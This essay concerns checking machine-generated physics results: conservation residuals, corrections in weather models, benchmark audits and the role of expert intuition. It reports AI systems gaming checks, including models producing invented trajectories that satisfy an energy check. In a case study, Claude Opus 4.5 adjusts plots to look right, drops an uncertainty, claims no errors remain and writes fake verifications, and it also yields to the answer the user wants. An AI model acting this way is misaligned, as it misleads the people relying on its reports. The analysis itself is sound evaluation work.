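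A penalty in training is weaker than a built-in constraint. Training adjusts a network to lower a score, and developers can add the size of the violation to that score. The network then roughly meets the condition on data like its training data, but may not elsewhere. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) tested this with networks of similar size that predicted motion under gravity one step at a time. The test ran for 2,000 steps, 100 times the length of the training runs. By about step 300, the relative energy error had reached 10,000, the top of the plot, in both a network trained with an energy penalty and one trained without it. The error levelled off in a model whose structure keeps it close to conserving a learned energy. In this test, training with the penalty therefore did not ensure that the network would pass an energy check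 on a long run.

Networks can also satisfy a penalty trivially. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes networks that learn to find conserved quantities from examples of motion. Training penalises any change in a network's output along a trajectory, so a network that returns 7 for every input avoids this penalty. The training score therefore includes a second term that requires the output to differ between starting states.

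Rewarding a model for passing the check, or discarding its answers until one passes, has a similar effect. For example, a script might ask a language model for pulley formulas and keep the first whose answer lies between 0 and 1.962 m/s². This usefully removes version B, but checking the surviving formula against the same bound gives no new information. If developers rewarded the model in training for staying within the bound, it could learn to always return nine-tenths of the massless-pulley value, which is within the bound whatever the pulley weighs.

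Finally, a program can correct the output afterwards. Suppose a forecast covering 100 cells has 3 units too much energy in one cell and is right in the other 99. The total is 3 units too high, so an energy balance catches the error. Subtracting 0.03 from every cell makes the total exact, but the faulty cell is still 2.97 units too high, and the other 99 are now 0.03 too low. The forecast now passes the check, whose failure was the only sign of an error.

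The correction slightly reduces the sum of the squared errors, from 9 to 8.91, but almost doubles the sum of the absolute errors, from 3 to 5.94. If the 3 extra units had been spread evenly over the cells, the same subtraction would have removed the error. A uniform correction can repair a drift that all cells share, but it does little for a local mistake, and the corrected total is the same in both cases.

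More elaborate corrections can improve results. In *Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections*, Rochman Sharabi and Louppe adjusted the outputs of neural networks that solve physical equations so that they fitted the equations better, without retraining the networks. The adjustments substantially reduced violations of the equations and gave more accurate solutions than networks trained with a physics penalty.

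*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) also reports a gain, for a network trained to predict pendulum videos. The network had learned a quantity resembling energy, but this quantity drifted when the network predicted on its own. Correcting the drift improved the predictions of every model trained on a pendulum that conserves energy. However, the researchers worked out the quantity from 52 trajectories and tested the correction on the same 52, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

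### Mass, water and energy in FuXi

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, added corrections to a version of the weather model FuXi, which forecasts in six-hour steps. After each step, the program makes four changes in a fixed order:

1. It replaces negative values of quantities such as rain and water vapour with zero.
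2. It adjusts the water in the lower atmosphere so that the mass of dry air stays the same as at the start of the forecast.
3. It scales the rain so that rain, evaporation and the change in the air's water balance.
4. It scales the temperature so that the change in energy matches the flows at the ground and at the top of the atmosphere.

The last three changes each use a single ratio for the whole globe. Sha and colleagues trained one model with these corrections and one without, and tested both on forecasts from 2020 and 2021.

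The residuals shrank as intended. The energy residual fell from the order of 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, to about 10⁹ watts. The water residual fell from about a billion kilograms to a thousand or less. The dry-air residual fell by 80 to 95%, and rounding limited any further reduction. These figures are a useful test of the correction code, since a bug would probably have left larger residuals. They don't show that the forecasts are good, because a forecast that put every storm in the wrong place could have the same residuals.

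The evidence that the corrections improved forecasts comes from tests they did not force the model to pass. One test measures how well a forecast separates dry, light-rain and heavy-rain days. In the first two days, the uncorrected model scored about 20% worse than HRES, ECMWF's conventional forecast. The corrected model was slightly worse than HRES up to day three and 5 to 7% better at longer range. Most of the improvement came from predicting less false drizzle in dry places such as the South Pole.

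Sha and colleagues say one global ratio can fix drizzle in particular places because of its effect on training. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 10 mm of rain in one cell but adds 0.2 mm of false drizzle in 50 others. The total is 20 mm instead of 10, so the correction halves all the rain. The drizzle drops to 0.1 mm, but the real storm drops to 5 mm, and the sum of the squared errors rises from 2 to 25.5. Training therefore penalises the drizzle much more heavily, and the model learns not to produce it. Applying the same correction only after training would halve the storm without teaching the model to avoid drizzle.

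Forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind also improved, mostly after day four. The paper's conclusion credits the corrections with gains of about 5% for typical quantities and up to 10% for water. But in the detailed results, both FuXi versions outperform HRES by about those amounts at day ten, so the corrections account for only part of the gains.

Both versions also lost fine detail in the wind and temperature equally as the forecast went on, so the corrected model's lower errors did not come from smoothing its forecasts more.

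### Language models told to conserve energy

A prompt can spoil a check just as training can. In *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, Rushdi asked six leading language models to numerically solve differential equations, which describe how a system changes from moment to moment. The models made three kinds of error, which can be illustrated with a weight on a spring that is pulled down and released.

| Kind of failure | How it might look for the spring | Energy residual | Step-by-step test |
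|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic divergence | the bounces grow without limit | large | fails |
| Trivial-invariant collapse | the weight stays where it was released | zero | fails |
| Phase drift | the weight bounces slightly too fast | zero or nearly zero | fails if the steps are short enough |

Rushdi's signal R measures the residual of energy, or of whatever else the system conserves. R catches the catastrophic failures but misses phase drift, just as the energy check missed the oscillator that ran 1% fast. It also misses a weight that never moves, since the weight's energy never changes. The second signal, S, tests whether each step agrees with the differential equation. With 100 steps per bounce, the released weight should reach about 6% of its top speed in the first step, so S rejects a motionless weight immediately.

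Neither signal needs the correct trajectory, although S needs the correct equation. Rushdi measured how well S predicts the true error with a rank correlation, which is 1 when S puts the solutions in exactly the same order as their true errors. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.99 for each of the six models, and between 0.81 and 0.90 when Rushdi left out one task at a time. A checker can therefore use S to decide which of a model's solutions to distrust first. However, a ranking doesn't show how large the errors are, and a correlation within each model doesn't show that S is useful for comparing one model with another.

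Some of the models gave consistent results. For others, the error varied by a factor of more than 1,000 across identical prompts, so one good trajectory from these models is poor evidence that the next will be good.

Rushdi also told the models to preserve the conserved quantities, and some then produced trajectories that did so but were wrong. For the spring, a model can easily do this by listing any positions within the range of the bounce and calculating the speed at each one that keeps the energy constant. R is then zero even though the motion is invented. After such an instruction, a small R may show only that the model followed the instruction.

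S is harder to satisfy with a wrong answer, because a trajectory that starts correctly and obeys the equation at every moment is correct. But this reasoning applies only if the test covers every moment.

### Zero residuals in equation discovery

Programs that search data for an unknown physical law often test a candidate by its residual, the mismatch between the two sides of the equation. Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery*, review 36 methods and warn that a near-zero residual can belong to a wrong solution. Their example is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes some systems that form irregular patterns. It says how fast the height u of the pattern changes at each point:

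rate of change of u = −u·uₓ − uₓₓ − uₓₓₓₓ

Each subscript x stands for one derivative with respect to position, so uₓ is the slope of the pattern. A proposed solution could match the required values at the start and at the edges but be 0 everywhere else. Where u is 0, it has no slope and doesn't change, so both sides of the equation are 0 and the residual is 0 too. The true solution is full of moving waves, but a residual measured only at later times misses the error, which lies entirely in the jump from the starting pattern to 0. Mathevon and colleagues add that such a jump isn't a valid solution mathematically, but that a learning program could still arrive at it unless someone takes precautions.

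An equation can have a small residual and still give very inaccurate predictions. In another of their examples, a candidate equation has coefficients that are 10 to 15% too small and two tiny extra terms. The squared error in its rates of change is 5% of the sum of the squared true rates, but the squared error in the patterns it predicts over 50 units of time is 63% of the sum of the squared true values. The true equation is chaotic, so small differences grow quickly, and even a nearly correct equation can eventually give inaccurate predictions. However, an equation with coefficients only 1 to 2% off had an error of 3% in its predicted patterns.

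When a program derives the equation from the data, a small residual is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the data fit the equation the program chose.

By the review's count, 27 of its 36 papers measure how well the equation predicts and 23 measure whether the method recovers a known equation, but only four report a test of physical consistency, such as a check on units, symmetry or conservation. The review's descriptions suggest that all four methods also build the tested property into the search or the training. If so, their good results on those tests are to be expected whether or not the equations are right.

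### Checks that can still fail

Before choosing a check, it helps to know how the output was made: which conditions the design guarantees, what the training score included, whether a program corrected the result, what the prompt asked for and how many attempts were discarded. If this is unknown, the residual, meaning the amount by which the output misses the law, may give a clue. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) compares laboratory measurements of voltage, current and resistance with data invented by language models. By Ohm's law, resistance equals voltage divided by current. The real data missed this by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy, while the invented data agreed to about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. Such close agreement means the models had calculated some of the numbers from the others.

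An exact match is suspicious only if the quantities were measured separately. The electrical power in the real data also matched the voltage and current almost perfectly, presumably because it was calculated from them.

The next step is to test something the model was not made to satisfy. A hybrid weather model, which combines equations with a neural network as NeuralGCM does, may be designed so that the network can only move air between cells. The total mass then stays constant whatever the network has learned. But the amount of air crossing a region's border depends on the network, so a budget for that region can still fail, as Lassen and colleagues explain.

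The new test is informative only if its result doesn't follow from a check the model is already forced to pass. If a correction makes the energy budget of every region balance, the global budget will balance too, so checking it adds no information.

Developers can also hold some checks back by deciding, before they build the model, not to use certain conditions in its design or training. Lassen and colleagues did something similar in their test of the Arctic circulation. They fixed the list of relationships to test before looking at any model's forecasts, so they couldn't pick the ones that a favoured model passed.

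If building a check into a model would improve it, as the rain correction improved FuXi, then saving that check for testing leaves the model worse than it could be. It therefore makes sense to build in the checks that help most and save others that would reveal different errors. For discovered equations, Mathevon and colleagues recommend starting with known physical properties and rejecting any equation that breaks one, then testing the rest on new starting conditions and over longer times. One of their examples is nearly identical to the true equation but has an extra term, x·u, that makes the law depend on position. Images of a surface textured by laser pulses show similar patterns everywhere, so the law should not depend on position, and a checker can reject that equation without running it.

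A held-back check becomes less informative as developers reuse it. If they keep changing a model until it passes, they are selecting for a pass, much like the script that kept requesting pulley formulas. The final test should then be one they haven't yet run.

When a program corrects its output, it should also record the size of the correction. In the example with 100 cells, if the program noted that it had removed 3 units, the checker would know that the uncorrected forecast was wrong by at least that much. The checker could not tell from the note which cell was at fault, but the original check did not identify the cell either.

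## What to believe after a pass or a failure

How confident to be in a result after it passes or fails a check depends on the check's catch rate, its false alarm rate and the share of results that were wrong to begin with, provided nobody built the model to pass that check.

### A working order

Before running any check, the checker should write down which quantity the question asks for, in what form and under what conditions. It then makes sense to start with the easiest checks. The table lists the checks from the earlier sections, roughly from easiest to hardest, and shows how the four faulty pulley formulas do on each.

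| Check | Effort | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | read the symbols | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Hard bound, 0 to 1.962 m/s² | one easy sum | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Swap the weights | one more run | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Equal weights | one more run | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| I = 0 | one more run | passes | passes | passes | fails |
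| I grows without limit | a few more runs | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| R shrinks to 0 | a few more runs | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Estimate, within a factor of ten | some guesswork | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| How fast a shrinks for a heavy pulley | short derivation | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Energy balance | short derivation | fails | fails | fails | fails |

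The first three checks rule out versions A, B and D within minutes. Version C, which halves the pulley's term, passes every check except the two that need a derivation. D passes the heavy-pulley test because counting a 2 kg weight twice barely changes the result when the pulley acts like 1,000 kg.

Setting I to 0 adds nothing after the swap test, since both checks catch only D. The next check should therefore be the easiest one that catches a kind of error the earlier checks would miss.

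The energy balance rejects all four kinds of faulty formula, so a checker might use it alone. Suppose 20 of 100 formulas are wrong, five of each kind, and the balance takes five minutes per formula while each of the other three checks takes one. The balance alone takes 500 minutes. Running the quick checks first takes 710, because the 80 correct formulas have to go through all four checks. If the balance took an hour per formula, running the quick checks first would save time, with 5,385 minutes against 6,000. The quick checks also help with repairs, since a failed dimension check points to the faulty term and an energy residual doesn't.

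For simulations, the conservation check can move to first place, because a program that has already calculated thousands of positions and speeds can add up the energy in a few lines of code.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose a model produces 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and a check rejects 60% of wrong results and 5% of correct ones. It would reject 12 of the 20 wrong results and 4 of the 80 correct ones.

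| Group | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Failed the check | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Passed the check | 8 | 76 | 9.5% |
| Passed a second, independent check too | 3.2 | 72.2 | 4.2% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same figures using odds, here the number of wrong results for each correct one. A failure multiplies the odds by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate, or 0.60/0.05 = 12. This raises the odds from 20 to 80, or 0.25, to 3, a 75% chance that the result is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by the share of wrong results that pass divided by the share of correct results that pass, or 0.40/0.95 = 0.42.

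The last row assumes that the second check catches 60% of the wrong results that got past the first. It will often catch fewer, because errors that one check misses tend to be hard for others to catch too. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, it rejects none of the 8 wrong results, and 9.5% of the results that passed are still wrong.

The same goes for a panel of language models that judge an answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses such judges to test models on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. It warns that the judges may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong.

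Suppose that only 2 of the 100 results are wrong. The same check rejects 1.2 of them on average, along with 4.9 correct results, so about 80% of failures are false alarms. Catching every error would lower that share only to 71%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would lower it to 29%. When errors are rare, loosening the tolerance helps more than making the check more sensitive, provided the looser tolerance still catches most of the errors.

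Another option is to reject a result only if it fails two independent checks. If 2 in 100 results are wrong, about 25% of the rejected results would be correct, but this rule would catch only 36% of the wrong ones.

### When to redo the work

The same figures help decide when to stop checking. Suppose acting on a wrong result would waste 40 hours and redoing the calculation takes 2. After one pass, the expected waste is 9.5% of 40 hours, or 3.8 hours, so redoing the calculation is worthwhile. After a second independent pass, the expected waste is 1.7 hours, which is less than the time needed to redo it. If a mistake could bring down a bridge, no realistic number of passes would justify skipping the recalculation.

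This assumes that redoing the work would find the error, which is more likely if the second calculation takes a different route and whoever does it hasn't seen the first answer. Redoing the work also makes sense when two checks disagree and nobody can find a fault in either, or when the remaining checks could only catch errors that earlier ones have already ruled out.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. Her account doesn't need a starting error rate.

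By this standard the equal-weights test is useless against the four faulty formulas, because all of them pass it. Severity also depends on the claim being tested. Setting I to 0 is a severe test of how a formula handles the weights, but it doesn't test the pulley's term. A check has no severity if the model was built to pass it.

A check's catch rate is close to its severity. If a check catches 60% of wrong results, a wrong result still passes 40% of the time. Two independent checks with that catch rate reduce this to 16%.

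Mayo objects to judging a single claim by the share of false claims in the pool it came from. A theory of gravity, for instance, doesn't become doubtful because most theories have failed. Her objection seems weaker for machine results, where one model answers thousands of similar questions and people can count its mistakes. But it is still a reason to choose the pool carefully, because a model's error rate on a benchmark may be very different from its error rate on a user's own problem.

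### How often strong models are wrong

In the test of 50 unpublished physics problems mentioned earlier, the best model came close to the 2% case. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected the problems from specialists, who could typically solve one in their own field in about a day or less. Each answer is hard to guess and is usually a number. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both ways.

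Each model tried each problem once. One miss in 50 is compatible with a true error rate from 0.1% to about 10%. If the error rate were 8%, as Astra's was without web search, about half the alarms from the check in the example would be false. The problems have definite answers and apply known techniques to new cases. Ordinary requests are often vaguer, so the error rate may be higher on those.

Chandra and colleagues report that Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case where a specialist's own solution proved wrong. The paper describes rechecking a specialist's solution only where it disagreed with Astra's, so a mistake that both made would have gone unnoticed. Such shared mistakes were probably rare, because the answers are hard to guess.

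The field theory benchmark shows how a changing error rate affects a check. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100%, and twelve models scored above 95%. A program first checked whether each answer was algebraically equal to the reference answer. If it couldn't confirm this, Claude Opus 5 compared the answer with the reference solution.

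| Model | Answers the program didn't accept | Judged correct after all |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49 of 75 | 5 (10%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 24 of 75 | 24 (100%) |

An answer from Llama that the program didn't accept was probably wrong. If the judge was right, every GPT-6.1-Sol answer that the program didn't accept was correct. Three specialists reviewed a sample of 60 answers, and the judge's verdicts on correctness were 98% consistent with theirs.

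Stronger models also make different kinds of errors. Wrong physics accounted for 47% of failures among the weaker half of the models and 23% among the stronger half. Failures to follow instructions, such as giving a different quantity from the one requested or not marking the final answer, made up 21% of the weaker half's failures and 32% of the stronger half's. Replacing the requested result with a familiar one made up 13% and 23%. Checks for impossible physics will therefore probably catch a smaller share of strong models' errors, and there will be fewer errors to catch.

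Some of the surviving errors resemble version C. In one problem about a heavy particle, GPT-5.6-Terra lost a factor of two in the square of the particle's mass, so its final answer had the right units but was about 1.4 times too large.

A correct answer can also come with a faulty derivation. Averaged over the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers didn't follow from the steps shown. This figure is less certain, because the judge's verdicts on reasoning were only 73% consistent with the specialists'. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, derived one expression, then used a different, correct one in the next step without explanation and got the right result. A pass therefore supports the answer but doesn't show that the reasoning will work on the next problem.

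### What an audit of 250 failures found

The Yale-led study *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined what a failure means when the check is an answer key. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the benchmarks' graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students then looked for the cause of each rejection.

| Cause | Rejected answers |
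|---|---|
| Faulty question or wrong reference answer | 143 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| Mistake by the model | 12 |

Two benchmarks with rule-based graders accounted for 88 of the 95 grading errors. One of their questions asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and got no credit, although this equals the answer key's √6·P/18.

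Some of the wrong answer keys would have failed a plausibility check. One question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. The key gave −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2, which GPT-5.6-Sol had found.

The count of 12 cases blamed on the model is uncertain. When a question was faulty, the reviewers blamed the benchmark regardless of the model's answer, so the 143 include an unknown number of bad answers. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the rejections and disagreed on 56. In 22 of those, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault, which is more than the 12 cases finally blamed on it. The reviewers also had an AI-written preliminary review. Nobody audited the 252 accepted answers, so the study measures false alarms but not missed errors.

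Ansari and colleagues also recalculated the scores after removing or repairing faulty questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by specialists, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47% to 79%. But the grader had accepted an answer from GPT-5.6-Sol during the audit on 104 of the 116 remaining questions, which biases the new set in its favour. The researchers reply that the model often had the right answer to the removed questions too. On another benchmark, CritPt, it scored 83% on 56 problems before any questions were repaired, compared with 32% on the full set of 70 under the official evaluation. Differences in grading seem to explain most of that gap.

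### Three suspects after a failure

When a result fails a check, the fault may lie in the result, the check or its reference value, or the law that the check assumes. The result is the obvious place to start if the model is wrong 20% of the time, but if it is wrong only 2% of the time, it is quicker to examine the check first.

One way to test the check itself is to run it on a case with a known answer, but the case has to involve the disputed part. Suppose a checker mistakenly halves the pulley's term in the energy balance and so rejects the correct 1.635 m/s². Trying the balance on a massless pulley won't reveal the mistake, because the pulley's term is zero either way. Trying it on a hoop will, because all of a hoop's mass moves at the speed of the string. A 1 kg hoop must therefore count as 1 kg in the balance, but the faulty version counts it as 0.5 kg.

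Reference values can be wrong for decades. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, used an AI model to predict boiling points. The predictions kept disagreeing with a widely used reference database more than 75 years old. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, then checked the original literature and found that the errors were in the database. Some of the bad values came from inaccurate measurements in century-old studies, which later reference works had copied, so comparing those works with one another would not have revealed the errors.

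People did the same with simpler models years earlier. *Materials data validation and imputation with an artificial neural network* (2018) lists melting temperatures in a materials database that were far from a neural network's predictions and were wrong according to primary sources. The paper estimates that about 0.3% of entries are faulty. At that rate, a check with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 28 false alarms for every real error it caught, so it makes sense to look up only the entries furthest from the prediction.

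When models disagree with a database, the models may be wrong. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) looked at entries in AFLOW, a database of calculated alloy properties, that conflicted with the consensus of eight learned models of the forces between atoms. Data from a second database, Alexandria, supported the models in 3,151 cases and AFLOW in 643. If Alexandria was right, the consensus was wrong in about 17% of these cases. Alexandria may not be an independent check, though, because developers have trained several models of this kind on its data.

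When a result fails a conservation check, the law is the least likely thing to be wrong, though parity conservation did turn out to be wrong for the weak force. More often someone has applied a sound law incorrectly, for example by leaving the neutrino out of the energy balance in beta decay. The law is worth suspecting only after independent calculations and measurements have confirmed the result.

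### The right answer to the wrong question

Checking a result alone cannot show that it answers the question asked. Suppose someone wants to know how fast the two pulley weights accelerate apart. Each accelerates at 1.635 m/s² in opposite directions, so the answer is 3.27 m/s². If a model returns 1.635 m/s², that answer has the right unit, lies within the bound of 1.962 m/s² for a single weight and is consistent with conservation of energy. A checker that misread the question the same way would even reject 3.27 m/s², because it exceeds that bound.

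Strong models make this kind of mistake. In all four attempts at one question from the Yale-led audit, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals, although the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. On one of the 50 unpublished problems, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of the ones in the question.

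Simulations are especially prone to passing plausibility checks while being wrong, because a program can solve the wrong problem correctly. If a wall should stay at 20 °C but the input file makes it insulating, the simulation still runs, its units are consistent, and its energy balances because no heat leaves through the wall.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation platform. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equation one by one, so a program can reconstruct the equation from it. For each of 220 tasks, the researchers compared the reconstructed equation with one that specialists had written. They scored the match from 0 to 1, giving most weight to errors in the equation's structure, and counted anything below 0.85 as wrong physics.

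Three language models wrote the files and got the error messages back so that they could repair them.

| Model | Files that ran | Ran with the wrong physics | Same, with feedback on the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% | 40.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% | 39.1% | 27.7% |

The percentages are shares of all 220 tasks, so a file that ran had a roughly even chance of having the right physics.

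Song and colleagues counted a file as running if the solver started before the first error, or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some of these simulations may never have reached a solution. The score also doesn't account for whether the grid is fine enough or for some wrong material values, so a file that passes can still give wrong numbers. Newer models would probably do better than these three.

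The feedback in the last column came from comparing each file with a list of terms, boundary conditions and starting conditions that the model wrote from the request. The model had no access to the specialists' version. If it misread the request when writing the list, the file would match the list, and the error would remain unless the person who made the request also read the list.

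## What the expert's intuition adds

Someone reading a model's list of equation terms and boundary conditions will spot a missing one only if they know what should be there. Nearly every check so far has relied on such knowledge. Much of it is expert intuition, a practised person's fast sense of what an answer should look like and what is wrong with it. An expert can do five separate jobs in checking.

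| Job | What it involved for the pulley |
|---|---|
| Recognising the kind of problem | seeing that nothing slips or rubs, so an energy balance applies |
| Choosing a check that could fail | trying a heavy pulley instead of equal weights |
| Supplying the expected answer | knowing the formula for a massless pulley and working out how fast a shrinks for a heavy one |
| Noticing an oddity nobody planned to test | nothing |
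| Reading a failure | seeing that friction could explain version D's missing energy but not version C's surplus |

The pulley example mainly needed recognition, a good choice of checks and some expected answers. Because the faults were invented, nobody had to notice anything unplanned, and interpreting the failures took little skill.

Some checks need less expertise than others. Hofmann and colleagues compare six ways of making sense of an equation, and a dimension check is the only one that requires almost no choices. Someone testing limits has to pick one, and the formula alone doesn't show which will be informative. For a falling body slowed by drag, letting gravity grow without limit correctly gives an infinite final speed, but many wrong formulas would too. Letting the fall last for a very long time is a better test, because the drag must then balance the weight, which fixes the speed.

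### A calculation by Claude Opus 4.5

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation he was confident he could do himself. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account in March 2026.

The calculation concerned collisions between electrons and positrons, which produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray, and theorists predict how often each value occurs. At one value, the Sudakov shoulder, the distribution has a kink and the usual approximations fail. Schwartz wanted a formula that works there, a comparison to simulated collisions, and an estimate of the uncertainty.

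He chose a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student so that he could check every step. He gave Claude only written instructions and never edited the files or pasted in his own calculations, though he allowed himself to pass on what OpenAI's and Google's models had written.

A single request for the whole paper failed with every leading model Schwartz tried. He then had the three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude worked through them and saved a summary of each. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations and plots. The final paper took more than 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and over 40 hours of computing. Schwartz estimates he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

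The first draft looked professional until the expert read it closely. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. A later plot had a convincing uncertainty band, which should have combined the uncertainties from the collision itself, the jets (narrow bundles of particles) and the low-energy radiation. Claude had dropped the collision uncertainty because it judged it too large, then smoothed the curve. Because Claude had adjusted the plot to look right, its appearance was not evidence that the result was correct.

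The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that the part describing the jets was wrong. Once he told Claude to derive that part from first principles, it corrected the formula.

These are some of the errors he describes and what exposed them.

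| Error | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Formulas in the draft that didn't match Claude's own notes | comparing the draft with the notes, file by file |
| Bugs in the equations and the code | standard cross-checks |
| A central formula taken from another system | Schwartz's knowledge of the subject, then hours of work |
| An uncertainty band with one part missing | his knowledge of what the band should contain |
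| An effect of low-energy radiation that Claude had asserted without deriving it | his sense that the set-up was off, then a fresh derivation |
| A stray log(4π) | his own check, after the other models had missed it too |

Two of the cross-checks resemble the tests used on the pulley. One is a kind of symmetry test. The calculation contains scales that the physicist may choose freely, and changing them must not change the prediction, apart from small terms the calculation leaves out. The other tests a known limit, since expanding the new formula term by term must give back the ordinary approximation. Each cross-check revealed bugs. Claude did each one in about five minutes, but only after Schwartz told it which check to run.

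Catching the other errors depended more on his knowledge of the subject. Standard checks might have caught some of them, but a formula copied whole from another system, like the massless-pulley formula, can be self-consistent and pass many tests.

Asking Claude to check its own work gave mixed results. When Schwartz asked whether the draft included all its earlier results, Claude found an incorrect formula. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, it admitted that it had been "masking the problem". A few days later it reported no more mistakes, although the central formula was still wrong. When asked to confirm that its formulas expanded correctly, it wrote supposed verifications containing coefficients that were not in the paper. Schwartz found that it tended to stop after the first error, so he repeated the request until it found no new ones.

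This was a single problem, which Schwartz chose because he could check it, and he doesn't report how many errors there were or how many he missed. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did well on the 50 unpublished problems described earlier, but that doesn't show whether it would avoid the difficulties he had in a two-week project.

Schwartz thinks the models mainly lack taste, a sense of which research directions will lead somewhere. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports that speakers at a physics meeting in Denver broadly agreed that people contribute taste or good questions. But Schwartz and Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who disagreed about much else, each predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade. Taste concerns what to work on, so a model could acquire it and still fail to notice that part of an uncertainty band is missing.

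### Where intuition comes from

Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, defined intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind, and that knowledge supplies the answer. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) cites estimates that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them.

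This fits how Schwartz noticed the odd ln 3 term. But someone who reviews other people's work learns both what correct results look like and how people tend to go wrong. Knowing what correct results look like should help with machine output too, but knowing how people go wrong may not. A student who is out of their depth usually works slowly and hands in something patchy. Claude produced a complete draft in three days and called it perfect, which Schwartz says no graduate student would have done. An expert who relaxes on seeing a polished draft may be relying on a pattern learned from people.

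Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot explain, such as how they pick out a familiar face in a crowd. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

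Collins later distinguished knowledge that people could put into words, but haven't, from knowledge that is hard to write down. Much of what Schwartz used seems to be the first kind. He could name the cross-checks in a few words, and once he found the missing part of the uncertainty band, he could say exactly what it was. Physicists may never have needed to warn students not to drop an uncertainty just because it looks too large.

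Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers drew out this sort of knowledge from nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. By going through particular cases with them, the researchers identified the signs. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The signs then became part of a training programme for new nurses.

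### When to trust it

Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied skilled experts such as fire commanders, agreed that people develop reliable intuition only when their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they have enough practice with rapid, clear feedback. On their account, an experienced fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse deserves more trust than a trader's feeling about a share price. They also cite a review that lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those without it.

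Physics meets the first condition well, since its laws don't change. The mistakes of a particular model are also somewhat regular. Schwartz, for example, learned that Claude kept returning to textbook conventions after he told it to use others. But new models appear every few months, so a checker's sense of where a model goes wrong can quickly become outdated.

Feedback is a bigger problem. A units error shows up in seconds, but an error like the one in Schwartz's central formula can take hours to confirm, and some errors in reference data have survived for decades. Feedback is also one-sided. Suppose an expert glances at 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 4 correct ones. Recalculating the 16 rejected results shows that three-quarters of the expert's suspicions were right, which encourages the expert. Nobody recalculates the 84 accepted results, so the 8 errors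 among them stay hidden. Recalculating a random 20 of the 84 would reveal about two of the errors.

The feedback can even mislead. Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he infected them because he didn't wash his hands. An expert who tests a hunch by asking the model about it can similarly get false confirmation. Schwartz found that under pressure Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified.

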